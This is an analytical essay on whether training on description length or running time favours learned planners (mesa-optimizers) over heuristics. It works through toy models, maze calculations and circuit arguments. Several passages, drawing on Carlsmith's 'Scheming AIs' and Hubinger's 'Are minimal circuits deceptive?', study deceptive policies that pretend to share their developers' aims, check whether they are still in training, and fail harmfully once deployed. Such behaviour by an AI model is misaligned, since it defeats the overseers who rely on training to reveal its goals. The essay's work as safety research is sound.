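Hubinger and colleagues have a separate argument for why diverse environments favour search, based on the work that training does rather than on program length. They measure this work in bits of optimization power. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so narrowing 1,024 possible policies to one takes 10 bits.

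Suppose training can apply P bits in total, and the environment has N instances that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on heuristics for particular instances, or it can build a search routine that applies x bits of its own whenever it runs. Building that routine costs f(x) bits. The rest are divided among the N instances, so each instance receives (P − f(x))/N bits from training and x bits from search. The model assumes that training chooses

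x* = argmax [ (P − f(x))/N + x ],

which means the value of x that makes the total per instance as large as possible, as long as f(x) is no greater than P.

Suppose f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. Increasing x by one bit adds one bit to every instance, but it takes about 2x bits from training, or 2x/N per instance. The gain equals the loss at x = N/2. Since x² cannot exceed 10,000, x cannot exceed 100.

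| Instances (N) | Search per instance (x*) | Training spent on search | Heuristics per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With two instances, training provides almost all the optimization directly, and search adds half a bit. With 200, training puts all 100 of its bits into the search routine. Beyond 200, x* stays at 100 because training has no more bits to use.

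Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. This rules out heuristics that work across instances but allows the search routine to work in all of them. A single wall-following rule can solve 200 loop-free mazes, so training doesn't have to divide its effort among them, which makes N effectively 1 and x* 0.5. One commenter similarly objected that the language model GPT-2 performs well on many different tasks with the same prediction policy.

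A small amount of sharing is enough to change the result. Suppose a tenth of the bits that training spends on heuristics help in every instance, and only the rest have to be divided. Each instance then receives

(P − x²)(0.1 + 0.9/N) + x.

With this much sharing, the best x for N = 200 is about 4.8 instead of 100, and it never goes above 5, however many instances there are. Search therefore levels off at a low value as the environment becomes more diverse, whereas in the original model it comes to dominate.

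The model also assumes that f(x) doesn't depend on N, so a search routine is equally hard to build however varied the environment is. A commenter objected that a planner needs to contain what was already learned about the environment in training, or it will repeat that work. Many problems that are hard in general are also easy when they have a particular structure, but a planner has to be built to use that structure. The reply from the paper's side was that f(x) only has to be relatively independent of the environment. If planners become harder to build as instances become more varied, diversity favours search less than it does in the model.

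### Altair's attempt at a theorem

Altair's formalization tries to combine short length and diverse environments into a statement that somebody could prove. Let T be the number of steps for which each policy runs, d the largest shortfall from ideal performance that the filter allows, and L the largest description length. Each policy would also have a degree of agent structure, say 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. The theorem would supply a function g such that every policy within these limits satisfies

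agent structure ≥ g(d, L, T).

A function that always equals zero would satisfy this but be uninformative. Altair hopes for a function that approaches 1 as the runs get longer, the shortfall gets smaller and the length limit gets tighter. With such a function, someone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had performed could calculate the minimum amount of agent structure it must have.

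The length limit rules out full lookup tables. With four possible observations at each step, such a table needs about 1.1 trillion rows for histories of 20 steps alone. But the limit must allow at least one agent, so it also allows every policy shorter than that agent, including the wall-follower. Like the upper bound, the length limit therefore doesn't exclude short policies that don't search, and only the choice of environments can rule them out.

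Most of the terms in the inequality are still undefined. Altair has not fixed the class of environments or the measure of performance, though he suggests expected utility, with more weight on environments that have shorter descriptions. The class of policies has to represent their internal structure as well as their behaviour, and nobody has said how to measure the degree of agent structure. In his talk, Altair suggests using description length to measure how many bits separate one algorithm from another. Wentworth proposes in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* that a search process should be a subsystem that takes in a problem or goal, returns a plan and otherwise exchanges almost no information with the rest of the system. Flint's agent might not meet this standard, because its modelling and planning are mixed together. Altair also allows that a whole set of policies may perform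 perfectly without agent structure, in which case the theorem would be false.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (Cross, 2026) proves a narrower version of this claim. It treats a policy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the goal and the history one symbol at a time and chooses an action based on its final state. Cross runs policies in a sequence of ever larger environments. A finite table eventually runs out of rows and falls back on a default action, so its total performance grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes that action. A policy whose performance grows faster than that of every one-action policy must choose each of at least two actions for infinitely many inputs. With a fixed number of states, it can do this only by returning to some of them, so the automaton must contain at least two distinct loops.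 Cross describes this as a long way from agent structure. A wall-follower's automaton also has such loops, since it turns left after infinitely many histories and right after infinitely many others.

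## How many bits does a planner save compared with a world model?

The searching policies in the maze examples were short because they received each maze as input. A policy that doesn't receive a map has to store one, and the map can be much longer than the planner. In a town with 1,000 junctions and four roads at each, it takes about 10 bits to name the junction where a road ends, so an irregular street plan takes about 40,000 bits. The plan of a city with a million junctions takes about 80 million bits, though the same planner works in both. The world model takes up a smaller share of the policy when the environment has a very short description, as a regular grid of streets and the rules of chess do.

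One objection to the compression argument rests on this difference in size. If a world model takes up nearly all of a policy's length, a preference for short policies is mainly a preference for short world models, and it gives little reason to expect search.

The strength of the objection depends on which policies one compares. Sharing one planner among many tasks saves very little compared with sharing one world model. But a policy with a planner and a world model can be vastly shorter than a policy with neither. If two policies have the same world model, but one uses heuristics instead of a planner, either can be shorter.

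### One planner for a hundred tasks

Suppose a planner takes 5,000 bits, a world model takes a billion bits, and a policy has to handle 100 tasks in the same environment. The policy could have a separate planner and world model for each task, or the tasks could share one or both. The table leaves out the goals, which take the same number of bits in every row.

| What the tasks share | Total length (bits) | Saving (bits) |
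|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 100,000,500,000 | 0 |
| The planner | 100,000,005,000 | 495,000 |
| The world model | 1,000,500,000 | 99,000,000,000 |
| Both | 1,000,005,000 | 99,000,495,000 |

Sharing the world model saves 200,000 times as many bits as sharing the planner. Once the tasks share a world model, merging the 100 planners shortens the policy by another 0.05%. Wentworth's argument that one retargetable search routine is shorter than many fixed-goal routines still holds, but the routine saves few of the policy's bits.

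Strictly speaking, all four rows have about the same description length. If the copies are identical, the shortest program defines the planner and the world model once and calls them 100 times. Copies add bits only where each one needs its own storage. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two measures of a network's simplicity that treat copies differently. The first is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. The second is the number of parameters the network uses to implement that algorithm. A network without loops may need separate parameters wherever it runs a planner, so the savings in the table are savings in parameters.

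### A policy with neither part

A policy without a planner or world model might store its responses directly. If each response takes 10 bits, 100 million responses take as many bits as the world model, and another 500 take as many as the planner. In an environment with 10 billion situations, the table of responses takes 100 billion bits, so a world model and planner save about 99 billion. A simplicity prior would favour the searching policy over the table by about 2^(9.9 × 10^10) to 1.

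The planner makes up only one part in 200,000 of the searching policy, but the world model saves bits only when combined with a planner or something else that chooses actions, because the world model itself only makes predictions. The comparison can strongly favour search even though most of the bits in it have nothing to do with the planner.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for circuits. In their simplest example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two chosen bits, and the agent earns a reward at each step when every bit is 0. A constant-depth circuit can compute the next state and the reward with a modest number of gates, but it needs exponentially many to compute the optimal value function, which gives the total reward still obtainable from a state. Flipping two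 bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only from states with an even number of 1s. A circuit that computes the value function must therefore determine whether that number is even, which is a standard example of a task that shallow circuits can't do with few gates.

They extended the result to a broad family of environments. In simulated robotics tasks, they also found that approximation errors were consistently smaller for the dynamics and rewards than for the optimal value function.

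This result holds for circuits of fixed depth but not for program length, because a short program can count the 1s with a loop. A policy also doesn't have to compute the value function. In the bit-flipping example, an agent acts optimally if it flips any two 1s while at least two remain, and otherwise flips the same bit twice so that nothing changes. A small, shallow circuit can follow this rule without search, even though the value function is hard to compute.

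### What a capable policy must contain

A policy that stores no explicit world model may still contain the information in one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves this for agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. A simple case illustrates the method. A guesser scores a point for correctly guessing whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is normally on with probability p. Someone then forces the lamp on in a random fraction q of cases and tells the guesser q. The lamp is now on with probability q + (1 − q)p, and the best guess is "on" once this exceeds one half. If an optimal guesser switches from "off" to "on" at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2.

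The full procedure makes many such changes to the environment's variables and notes where the best decision switches. This reveals the causal links among all the variables that affect the agent's score, along with their probabilities. The agent doesn't have to observe all of these variables. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has small errors and may lack some weak links.

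The theorem requires the agent to make good decisions under a very large set of changes, though the agent may know which change has occurred. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a classifier labels an image. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this assumption, but in the cases they prove, the agent has no sequence of actions to plan.

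The later theorem by Richens and colleagues does cover sequences of actions. To estimate how likely an action is to have a certain outcome, it uses pairs of goals that both involve trying the action n times. In one, the outcome must occur at most r times, and in the other it must occur more than r times. Suppose n is 10, and an optimal policy chooses "more than r" when r is 2 or less and "at most r" when r is 3 or more. The median number of times the outcome occurs is then 3, so its probability is roughly between 0.26 and 0.35.

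They tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Cifuentes's proof for partially observed environments shows especially clearly that a policy can encode a world model without planning. The optimal policy in this proof commits to one of two goals with its first action and then moves at random. The environment is finite, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so random movement eventually gives it as many tries at the required action as it needs. The goals have no deadline, so no other way of moving does better. The agent only has to know at the start which goal it is more likely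 to achieve, and it could look this up in a table.

Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized. The result also depends on goals that refer to the environment's real states. If goals referred only to the agent's observations and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities.

Where the theorems apply, every plausible candidate for the shortest policy must encode much the same information about the environment, but the candidates may choose actions in different ways.

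### The same world model without a planner

A policy can sometimes read its actions directly from its world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many kinds of systems, including learned simulators, video generators and models that predict both observations and actions. For example, a model trained on recordings of good drivers may predict which road a driver will take at each junction, and a policy can then take that road without comparing routes.

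When two policies have the same billion-bit world model, its length cancels out. What remains is the planner and its goals on one side and the heuristics on the other. Let p be the length of the planner, k the number of tasks, g the length of each goal and h the length of the heuristic for each task. The searching policy is shorter when

h − g > p / k.

If a planner takes 5,000 bits and each of 100 tasks needs a 100-bit goal, search takes 15,000 bits in total. This is shorter than storing a heuristic for each task if each heuristic takes more than 150 bits. The heuristics take 100,000 bits if each is 1,000 bits long, but only 12,000 if each is 120 bits long, which is 3,000 fewer than search.

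This formula favours search as the number of tasks grows because it gives every task its own heuristic. But one heuristic can serve many tasks if it takes the goal as input. For example, a driver can follow road signs to the district that contains the destination. If this rule takes 400 bits, the rule and 100 goals take 10,400 bits, which is 4,600 fewer than the planner and the same goals. Adding more goals doesn't change the difference.

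Changing what a large language model does can take very few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) started with a 7.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that solved 76% of the test problems in a set of school mathematics questions. They added 13 parameters, totalling 208 bits, and used fixed random matrices to spread their effect through the model. Training only these parameters with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised accuracy to 91%. Training 13 parameters on worked solutions instead raised it only to 83%.

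On six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2. Those 13 parameters take up 208 bits, but they probably draw mostly on abilities the model already had, so 208 bits is not the length of a planner. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its earlier training. The experiment shows that a short addition can make much better use of a long model, but it doesn't show whether the improved model searches.

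### When a small difference in length matters

Suppose the searching policy is 5,000 bits shorter than a policy with the same world model and heuristics. That is only 0.0005% of the total length, but an exact simplicity prior favours search by 2^5,000 to 1, or about 10^1,505 to 1. These odds don't depend on the size of the world model, because both policies include it.

We can conclude that such a small saving barely favours search only if we also assume either that training responds just to large differences in length or that other pressures outweigh small differences. The table illustrates the first possibility with priors that differ in how many extra bits it takes to halve a policy's weight.

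| Extra bits that halve the weight | Odds from saving 5,000 bits | Odds from saving 495,000 bits | Odds from saving 9.9 × 10^10 bits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2^5,000 to 1 | 2^495,000 to 1 | 2^(9.9 × 10^10) to 1 |
| 1,000 | 32 to 1 | 2^495 to 1 | 2^99,000,000 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 to 1 | about 8 × 10^14 to 1 | 2^9,900,000 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.003 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2^99,000 to 1 |

In the last row, training would almost certainly produce a shared world model but would only weakly favour a shared planner, which is the situation the objection depends on. In the row for 10,000 bits, a single planner's 5,000 bits would have little effect on training, but training would still strongly favour sharing one planner among 100 tasks, provided each copy took extra parameters.

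Carlsmith makes a similar argument about goals. He considers whether training favours AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims, since their real goals could be simpler. He discusses a toy analysis by Evan Hubinger in which the systems have the same world model and optimization procedure and differ only in their goals. A goal can then point to a concept that the world model already contains. If there are 2^50 concepts, a pointer needs about 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the pointer would take up one 20-billionth of a trillion-parameter network, so Carlsmith thinks the advantage of a simpler goal is probably very small.

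Under an exact simplicity prior, however, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 10^15. Carlsmith explicitly doesn't assume that training selects networks in proportion to such a prior. He finds it most convincing that training prefers simpler algorithms because they leave parameters free for other uses, which can raise the network's reward. On that explanation, the relative size of a saving matters, because another 50 or 5,000 parameters would do very little for a network that already has a trillion. This is a good reason to accept the premise if freed capacity is the main source of the preference.

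Wentworth instead argues that the fewer parameters a policy needs, the more of them can vary without changing its behaviour, so the policy fills a larger volume of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. Suppose each needed parameter has to stay within a particular tenth of its range. Freeing 5,000 parameters then makes the volume 10^5,000 times as large, regardless of how many other parameters the network has. If volume decides which policy training finds, even small savings in parameters matter a great deal.

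Vendrov replied that training favours small weights rather than short descriptions. Weight decay, a common training method, in effect penalizes the sum of the squared weights. A planner with 100 weights of size 3 has a sum of 900, while a set of heuristics with 10,000 weights of size 0.1 has a sum of 100, so the heuristics would have the lower penalty despite using 100 times as many weights. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, suggested that favouring small weights might be nearly equivalent to favouring short descriptions. He sketched a calculation in which solutions with fewer and smaller independent features occupy broader regions of parameter space, but he wasn't sure that this corresponded exactly to description length.

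Training may also produce policies that are longer than necessary. Suppose the excess length of each kind of policy varies independently from run to run, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50,000 bits. The kind whose shortest version is 5,000 bits shorter would then be shorter in only about 53% of comparisons. A limit on running time could also outweigh a 5,000-bit difference, but the logarithmic time penalty in S_Kt could do so only if search were more than 2^5,000 times slower.

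The premise is harder to defend when training adds something small to an existing model. In the main experiment by Morris and colleagues, the reward for each attempt at a problem showed only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of useful information. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the set, the rewards provided at most 90,000 bits. That is enough to specify a 5,000-bit planner, but a billion-bit world model would need about 11,000 times as much. When training provides so little information, a few thousand bits are a substantial amount, however long the existing model is.

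A direct test would use tasks with two known solutions whose lengths differ by a controlled amount. Researchers could train many networks from random starting points and count how often each solution appears. The premise would be supported if the odds hardly changed as the difference in length grew by thousands of bits, and wrong if the odds doubled with each extra bit.

### Where the heuristics belong

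The figure of 5,000 bits may be realistic only for brute-force search, which has to check about a trillion lists of moves in the 20-move mazes. An efficient planner needs heuristics to narrow these down, and the heuristics may be much longer than the planner itself. If they take a million bits and count as part of the planner, sharing the planner among 100 tasks saves about 99 million bits instead of 495,000. Sharing the world model still saves about a thousand times as much.

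The searching policy has the same total length whether we count the heuristics as part of the planner or the world model. When we compare it with a policy that has no planner, the bits for the heuristics cancel out only if that policy would need them too.

On Wentworth's account, many heuristics reflect constraints that many problems in an environment share, such as physical laws or limits on time and money. Knowing that a bridge is always jammed at five o'clock helps a planner rule out routes, but it also helps predict journey times. An accurate world model would contain this fact anyway, so it is reasonable to count its bits there. A policy without a planner could also use the fact, for instance by always avoiding the bridge at five. If heuristics work for many goals, then both general-purpose search and policies that rely only on heuristics take fewer bits to specify.

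Whether the directions used by the road-sign rule belong to the world model or the policy depends on whether the town has signs. If it does, a model that predicts what a driver sees has to include the signs, and the rule needs only 400 bits. If it doesn't, the policy has to store the directions itself. Recording which of four roads to take from each of 1,000 junctions to each of 20 districts requires 40,000 bits, as many as the street plan. A planner could work out these directions from the street plan, so they are stored results of search, not additional facts about the town. They therefore count as part of the heuristic policy, which now needs 50,400 bits for the rule, the directions and 100 goals. The searching policy still needs 15,000 bits for its planner and goals.

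A planner can also generate heuristics by relaxing a problem, for example by ignoring the walls of a maze. In a comment under Wentworth's post, Leon Lang doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because a planner must already represent problems in a suitable way to follow it. If a problem has ten separate constraints, there are 1,024 ways to choose which ones to ignore, so a stored 10-bit hint can specify the choice. The hint is this short only because the planner already has a list of the constraints. The code or knowledge that produces this list may be much longer, and some of it may belong to the world model.

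Wentworth also expects efficient planners to store solutions to subproblems that come up often. Under a pure simplicity prior, the shortest policy need not store any solution or heuristic that it can recompute, and it can use brute force even if this takes a trillion checks. The objection that only brute-force search is short therefore matters only when running time is limited or penalized. In that case, a searching policy needs bits for heuristics or for a way to generate them, and a policy without a planner needs bits for any search results that its world model doesn't already contain.

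## Does charging for running time favour heuristics over search?

A policy that searches can have a shorter description because it works out its actions when it needs them, and a simplicity prior ignores how long this takes. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized that penalizing description length favours mesa-optimizers, while penalizing running time disfavours them. They reasoned that either training or the learned policy has to do the work of finding good actions. A time penalty counts only the policy's share, so it favours computing useful heuristics during training and leaving the policy to do little more than apply them. They added that many models at the time used far more computation in training than when they were run, which already favoured doing most of the work in training.

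The toy model of diverse environments from Hubinger and colleagues shows how large the effect could be. In the earlier calculation for 200 instances, all of the training effort went into a search routine that applied 100 bits of optimization. A brute-force search would have to evaluate 2^100 candidates to achieve this, which no computer could do. Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that limited computing power must cap the number of bits. If the policy has time to evaluate about a million candidates, the cap is 20 bits. Under the earlier assumptions, a 20-bit search routine takes 400 bits of training effort, and the remaining 9,600 go into heuristics, or 48 bits per instance. With this cap, the policy still searches, but 96% of the training effort goes into heuristics.

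### Running times in the maze example

In the maze example, the planner took 500 bits and the table policy stored each 20-move route in 40 bits. If the planner uses brute force, it may have to try up to 4^20 lists of moves (about 1.1 trillion) to find one that reaches the exit.

Breadth-first search finds the same route with far less work. It examines every cell one move from the entrance, then every cell two moves away, and so on, and records how it first reached each one. Any later route to the same cell is at least as long, so the search can drop that route and everything that continues from it. In a maze of 900 cells with up to four neighbours each, the search takes at most about 3,600 steps.

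The table shows each searching policy's score and the number of mazes at which it first beats the table policy. The calculations count each list of moves as one step, assume both planners have the same length, and leave out the time the table policy needs to look up a route.

| Charge for time | Brute-force score | Mazes needed | Breadth-first score | Mazes needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 500 | 13 | 500 | 13 |
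| log₂ of the number of steps | 540 | 14 | about 512 | 13 |
| One bit per 1,000 steps | about 1.1 billion | about 27 million | about 504 | 13 |
| One bit per step | about 1.1 trillion | about 27 billion | about 4,100 | about 100 |
| Limit of a million steps | over the limit | none | 500 | 13 |

Under the logarithmic charge, trying a trillion plans adds 40 bits, the same as storing one more route, so the break-even point between brute force and the table moves by one maze. Under Schmidhuber's original speed prior, which counts program length twice, the two tie at 13 mazes. A charge of one bit per 1,000 steps moves the break-even point to 27 million mazes. A limit of a million steps rules out brute force even for ten-move mazes.

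Of these changes, only the harsh charge of one bit per step has much effect on breadth-first search. Its program may be longer than the brute-force one because it has to keep track of the cells it has reached. If this adds 100 bits, breadth-first search beats the table once there are 16 or more mazes under any of the first three charges. Whether charging for time favours stored answers over search therefore depends on both the form of the charge and the search algorithm.

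The form of the charge also determines how much precomputation is worthwhile. A heuristic that made brute force instantaneous would save 40 bits under the logarithmic charge, so it would be worth adding only if it took fewer than 40 bits. At one bit per 1,000 steps, it would be worth adding at any length up to about 1.1 billion bits. The 2019 hypothesis is plausible for a linear charge or a tight limit, but a logarithmic charge rewards precomputation very little.

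*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a literature review, distinguishes charging for a program's average running time from charging for its longest. The difference can matter for search. If the hardest maze takes 3,600 steps, a policy can use up to 3,600 steps on every other maze without increasing a charge on the longest running time. That is enough to solve five-move mazes by brute force, which means trying 1,024 lists of moves. A charge on the average would count those steps.

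Limiting running time favours heuristics over search only where good heuristics exist. Breadth-first search is fast on a grid because many routes lead to the same cell, which it needs to explore only once. In the hash game described earlier, different sequences of moves practically never produce the same string, so search cannot save work this way. If the game lasts 60 turns and the player wins only if the first 40 bits of the final string are all 1, search needs about a trillion attempts on average. With a limit of a million steps, search is almost certain to fail, but no heuristic can take its place. Only stored answers for known starting strings would work.

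### A fixed budget of computation

Vendrov argues against inner search in *Inner search processes are not compute efficient* (2022). He thinks people expect search because they write programs under unusual conditions. A programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's, so programmers prefer short programs even when they are slow. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

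Vendrov illustrates neural network training with a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The aim of training is to find the parameters that give the best approximate solution within these limits. Search uses computation and memory that could be used to run a better policy, and Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favours short programs strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

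His budget comes to 5 billion multiply-adds. If predicting and scoring one plan takes 5 million, the network can consider at most 1,000 plans, and choosing the best of these applies about 10 bits of optimization. A policy without search could instead use all 5 billion for a single, much more detailed assessment of the situation. Search is better only if comparing 1,000 roughly assessed plans leads to better actions.

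This argument differs from one based on a speed prior. A network gets no reward for leaving half its budget unused, and Vendrov says that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed instead of selecting for speed. His setting is closer to a simplicity prior with a time limit, where training also selects among ways of using the available time based on how well they perform.

How well search competes with heuristics depends partly on the quality of the world model. A commenter under the online version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that search generalizes well only if the policy can accurately determine its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. If a world model predicts each move correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts a whole 20-move plan correctly only about 36% of the time. Comparing more plans does not fix these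 errors, so the policy may gain more from using that time to improve its predictions.

Vendrov allows that heuristics save little or no computation over search in randomized mazes and other tasks with few regularities to exploit, so a preference for short programs could favour search there. He also limits his argument to selection, so training could still produce a goal-directed controller.

Evolution is another exception, since it produced human brains that plan. It selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, and Vendrov and Hubinger et al. both think this bottleneck creates pressure to compress the brain's structure. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly, so the human example may be a poor guide to it. Vendrov adds that future training methods could have a similar bottleneck, for example if developers spread training over many machines with slow connections between them.

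### Search that does little enumeration

Wentworth replied that Vendrov's objection applies mainly to brute force, because good general-purpose search evaluates few candidates directly. Gradient descent, for instance, searches for a point that scores well on a given objective, but it spends almost all of its computation calculating which way to move. Such techniques, like the heuristics and stored solutions discussed earlier, work on a wide range of problems, so a policy can be fast without giving up general-purpose search.

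On a large open field with the exit 20 cells due east, for example, breadth-first search spreads in all directions and examines about 760 cells before reaching the exit. A*, guided by straight-line distance, examines about 20 cells along the direct line, so the short distance formula replaces most of the search. In a winding maze, the straight line to the exit often runs into a wall, and A* saves much less.

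Vendrov noted that human problem-solvers may consider only a few dozen possibilities directly, and he would not call their reasoning very search-like. In his view, a perfectly efficient search would never consider a bad action, so it would amount to optimal control. Under his definition, a process counts as less of a search as it becomes more efficient, which is not the case under Wentworth's.

Their disagreement is therefore partly about words. But Vendrov did change his prediction when he conceded that training may produce something like A* despite its computational overhead, and he added Wentworth's arguments to his post as a further exception. His concession fits the maze results. A penalty on running time can strongly favour adding heuristics to a planner without favouring removing the planner, because a small amount of well-guided search may take very little time.

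### The fastest policy may be a table

Putting all the weight on speed creates the opposite problem. A commenter under *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argued that a pure speed prior doesn't generalize at all and would select a lookup table of the training data, arranged as a binary search tree. Such a tree finds one of 100 mazes in at most seven comparisons and one of a million in about 20. Breadth-first search may need 3,600 steps, so the table is faster however many mazes it stores, but it has no answer for a maze outside the training set.

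The post's author agreed that the extreme version is degenerate but replied that real training has a finite budget and trades speed against length. Within that budget, a slightly longer and faster program will often do much better than the shortest one.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out that neither average nor maximum running time defines a proper prior over Turing machines without a simplicity term. Infinitely many machines can have the same running time, so giving each of them the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Circuit size avoids this problem because only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates and inputs, but a prior based on circuit size already includes some preference for simplicity.

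Hubinger raised an empirical objection based on double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak near the point where the network can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. If smaller networks count as faster, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one near this peak. According to the review, however, size may be the wrong measure of speed. Networks of different widths and depths can perform equally well, so a penalty on depth might produce wide, shallow networks without making them generalize worse.

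### Can the smallest circuit contain a planner?

Hubinger and colleagues turned the time-penalty hypothesis into what they called a speculative conjecture that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer.

The conjecture draws on Christiano's question in *Open question* (2018). He was concerned about a learned program that predicts well only because this serves some other goal, and that might stop predicting well under different conditions. He suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would never contain such a program. If a circuit's reasoning always concludes that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out the reasoning and just predict.

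The intuition that penalising running time removes ulterior motives doesn't extend easily to removing search. A planner that already has the intended goal may have no unnecessary reasoning to remove. Replacing its search with the result works only if the result is always the same, and in mazes it changes with the map.

Path-finding gives some reason to doubt the conjecture. Suppose the input is a map of 900 cells, each open or blocked. The entrance and exit are fixed, a single 20-move route connects them, and the circuit has to output the first move. The circuit can mark the exit and then, in each of 19 rounds, mark every open cell next to a marked one. The correct first move leads to the marked cell beside the entrance. At about five gates per cell per round, this takes about 86,000 gates. This circuit is breadth-first search with the loop written out, and it works for every such map, whereas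 a table would need an astronomical number of rows. A smaller circuit that avoids exploring routes may exist, so the example doesn't prove that the smallest circuit searches. But the conjecture requires such a circuit, and it is far from obvious what it would look like.

The claim about depth looks weaker still, because a circuit can check every route in parallel. Checking that 20 cells are open takes five levels of gates, and combining the results for all 2^38 lists of moves that begin with a given move takes 38 more. The whole comparison fits in about 45 levels, so minimizing depth alone does little to discourage parallel search.

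Christiano expected his claim to be difficult to prove, partly because nobody had defined the relevant terms precisely. A proof also couldn't rely on an efficient procedure for turning a circuit into a smaller one that does the same task, because the circuit's parts may be so entangled, or even encrypted, that no such procedure exists. He thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods involve a strong simplicity prior. He valued it mainly as a way to develop concepts for more important problems.

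### Hubinger's argument from learning to learn

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argued that selecting the smallest circuit would not guarantee safety, because that circuit could still be deceptive, doing well in training but failing harmfully elsewhere. A deceptive policy may have to spend time checking whether it is still in training, so one might hope that selecting for speed would remove it.

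His argument starts from a set of tasks that require learning, such as "classify this image according to this training data". He assumes that the smallest circuit for the whole set works by searching for a good policy and then running it, and that this search finds a deceptive policy for at least one task. He then combines the tasks into a single larger task, in which each run begins in one of the original tasks and stays there. A circuit's average performance on the larger task is the same as its average over the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. That circuit runs a deceptive policy whenever a run begins in a task for which its search finds one.

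The argument relies on the fact that the fastest search need not find the fastest policy. Suppose a search takes 1,000 steps to test each candidate policy. After 10 tests it would find a policy that takes 1,000 steps to run, and after a million tests it would find one that takes 100. Finding and running the first policy takes 11,000 steps in total, compared with about a billion for the second. Selecting for fewer total steps therefore favours the slower policy, so a circuit selected for speed can contain a search that doesn't select policies for speed.

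Rohin Shah questioned the first assumption. He argued that people use machine learning because they can't write the right policy directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't depend on what people know how to write. If speed pressure removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also replace a search with the correct result. Hubinger answered that a table may need less computation for a few tasks, but the computation it needs grows with every task added, while a learning algorithm needs a constant amount of time per task. He gave the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, which has a single valley, and said he would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent.

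Shah accepted that a table could not handle infinitely many inputs but still expected very good heuristics to beat general learning. Quadratic functions support his view, because a circuit can find the minimum by solving linear equations, without trying any candidates. Arbitrary convex functions have no such formula, so the opposite view is most plausible for sets of tasks too varied for any direct method.

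Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, or any fact about deception. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit also has that property. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general and said the story about search was meant to make its assumptions plausible. The proof assumes the kind of circuit that the 2019 conjecture rules out, so it doesn't refute the conjecture. But if such circuits exist, the safety benefits of penalizing running time don't extend to the policies they find.

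*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes James Lucassen's attempt to find a prior under which minimising a whole circuit also minimises the part for each task. He used circuits in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate, so separate tasks cannot share gates. But such a circuit has to recompute an intermediate result every time it needs it, which probably makes this approach too restrictive for interesting problems.

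### Handing the work to an inner search

A related argument by Christiano about programs shows that a mild penalty on running time can favour search. Suppose we want a program with a property that is easy to describe and check, but every program with that property is long. A short policy can describe the property, search for a program that has it and then run that program.

Let the direct program take ℓ bits and 2^s steps, and let each doubling of running time cost c bits. Its score is ℓ + cs. Describing the property and a brute-force search takes p bits, and the search needs about 2^(ℓ+s) steps if it tries programs in order of length plus the logarithm of running time. Its score is p + c(ℓ + s), so the inner search scores better when

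p < (1 − c)ℓ.

Under S_Kt, c is 1 and brute force never wins, because searching over one more bit doubles the running time, which cancels the bit saved in program length. Christiano therefore regards this as the lowest reasonable penalty on running time. Schmidhuber's original prior penalises running time half as much relative to length, so c is ½. With that penalty, the direct program in Christiano's example, which has 1,000 bits and takes 2^2,000 steps, scores 2,000. The inner search takes 2^3,000 steps and scores 1,500 plus its length p, so it wins if p is less than 500 bits.

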